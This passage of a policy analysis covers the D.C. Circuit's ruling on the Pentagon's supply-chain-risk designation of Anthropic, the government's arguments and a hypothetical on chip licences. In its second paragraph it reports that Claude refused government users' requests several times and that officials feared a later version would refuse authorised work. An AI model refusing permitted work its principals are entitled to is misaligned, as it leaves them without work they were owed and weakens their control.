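The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must bring challenges under that Act in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. On 8 April, three judges declined to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

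The same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had refused government users' requests more than once. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

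On speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the Act requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered this harmless (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

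The majority said its decision did not conflict with the California ruling, because the two laws define the risk differently. But the judges also disagreed about the cause of the ban. Lin thought the public criticism had provoked it, while the majority blamed the failed negotiation. They disagreed about the skipped hearing too, perhaps because the majority relied on how Anthropic trains Claude, which a hearing would not have disproved, rather than on the mistaken belief that the company could interfere with Claude later.

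Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

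For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not stop the rest of the government from using Claude.

### The government's case

A military buyer has good reasons to avoid a supplier whose restrictions could block a lawful mission. Michael told CNBC in November that he could not rely on a company that forbids weapons development when most of his suppliers develop weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to the company's limits. If so, an officer facing an incoming missile might have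 had to wait for Anthropic's approval.

This argument justifies the Pentagon dropping Claude, which Judge Lin agreed it could do. It also partly supports the narrower ban that the D.C. Circuit upheld, because a contractor could build Claude into a weapon and pass the restrictions on. But it does not justify making the federal housing regulator stop using Claude, or barring a defence contractor from using it for its own payroll.

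The Pentagon's conduct also makes its alarm less convincing. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A buyer can depend on a product and still want to replace it, but the six-month phase-out suggests that officials did not expect imminent sabotage.

### What carries over to lasting controls

The government used a power that Congress created mainly to address foreign threats, and one court accepted its use against Anthropic because the 2018 Act covers "any person", while the older law refers to an "adversary". People drafting a chip law should expect future officials to use its wording as broadly as it allows. A clause that let officials refuse a licence to any person who poses a security risk would invite a similar dispute.

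Overlapping powers also weaken the safeguards in any one law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". Careful limits on chip licences would do little to protect a developer if officials could block the same chips under a vaguer emergency law.

The older law required several people to take part, but this did little to restrain officials who all answered to the same president. Hegseth had to consult other officials, put his reasons in writing, consider milder measures and notify Congress. But he announced the result before any of these steps was finished, and the officials who recommended it worked for him. Within days, the Treasury and the federal housing regulator announced that they were ending their use of Claude.

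Winning in court did not undo the practical effects either. By June the Pentagon had moved about two thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

This evidence comes from one purchasing dispute with one administration, and no AI registry or chip mechanism was involved. A government choosing its suppliers has more freedom than a regulator deciding whether a company may operate, so courts might be stricter with a regulator. The case is also visible only because Anthropic refused and sued. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether those suppliers agreed with him or gave in.

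### A thought experiment: the same dispute with chip licences

In this hypothetical scenario, every advanced chip in the United States needs a government licence to operate. Each licence lasts seven days, renewals are spread evenly across the week, and the president can instruct the agency that issues them. On 27 February, he tells the agency to stop renewing licences for the chips that Anthropic uses.

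Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and each licence applies to a chip, regardless of which customer uses it. Officials would therefore have to tell cloud companies to remove Anthropic or lose the licences for those machines. Most companies would probably comply quickly. If they left Anthropic on the machines, a seventh of the chips would stop each day. The table compares this with what happened, and with a design that keeps chips running for 30 days after a refusal.

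| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened | Seven-day licences | Licences with a 30-day reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | The government announced the ban | Renewals stop | All chips run |
| 6 March | 7 | Agencies were removing Claude | The last chips stop | All chips run |
| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic sued | No chips run | All chips run |
| 26 March | 27 | Lin granted an injunction, delayed by a week | No chips run | All chips run |
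| 29 March | 30 | The injunction was still on hold | No chips run | The reserve runs out |
| 2 April | 34 | The injunction took effect | Chips restart | Chips restart |

Without a reserve, Anthropic would have had no working chips three days before it sued, and would have stayed shut for 27 days. Under the actual ban, it could still sell to everyone else. The company told the court the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but in November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

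The table probably exaggerates the delay. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, and a complete shutdown is a more obvious emergency than lost contracts. The D.C. Circuit could hardly have called the harm contained if Claude had stopped working for every customer. Lin might also have dropped the seven-day delay, and then the design with a reserve would have avoided any shutdown.

But if the licence law had copied the 2018 Act, the D.C. Circuit would have heard the case instead. That court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation on day 40 and upheld it on day 210. A 30-day reserve would have run out before either decision.

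The threat of refusing a licence might have mattered more than an actual refusal. Anthropic could reject Hegseth's ultimatum partly because it expected to survive the consequences. If it had faced closure within a week, it might have given in, and there would have been no lawsuit or public ruling. A rule requiring the licence issuer to publish every refusal would not have revealed the threat, because no licence would have been refused.

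A licence may also have changed less. The government could already put heavy pressure on Anthropic, as it did in June when the company took two models offline after new export controls. Shutting down a service that so many businesses use would also have been far more unpopular than cancelling military contracts. A licence would still have let the government act faster and without other people's cooperation, because chips would have stopped working without one. Hegseth's widest ban depended on suppliers obeying an order that he had no power to give, and they had time to ask their lawyers.

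The outcome would depend heavily on the licence's design. Suppose renewal was automatic unless four of five bodies agreed to refuse it. If all five were agencies run by presidential appointees, the events of February suggest that they would have refused. If two were courts or other bodies that the president could not instruct, he would have needed to persuade at least one of them to refuse. If the chips had carried only a location check that could not disable them, the dispute would have gone almost exactly as it did.
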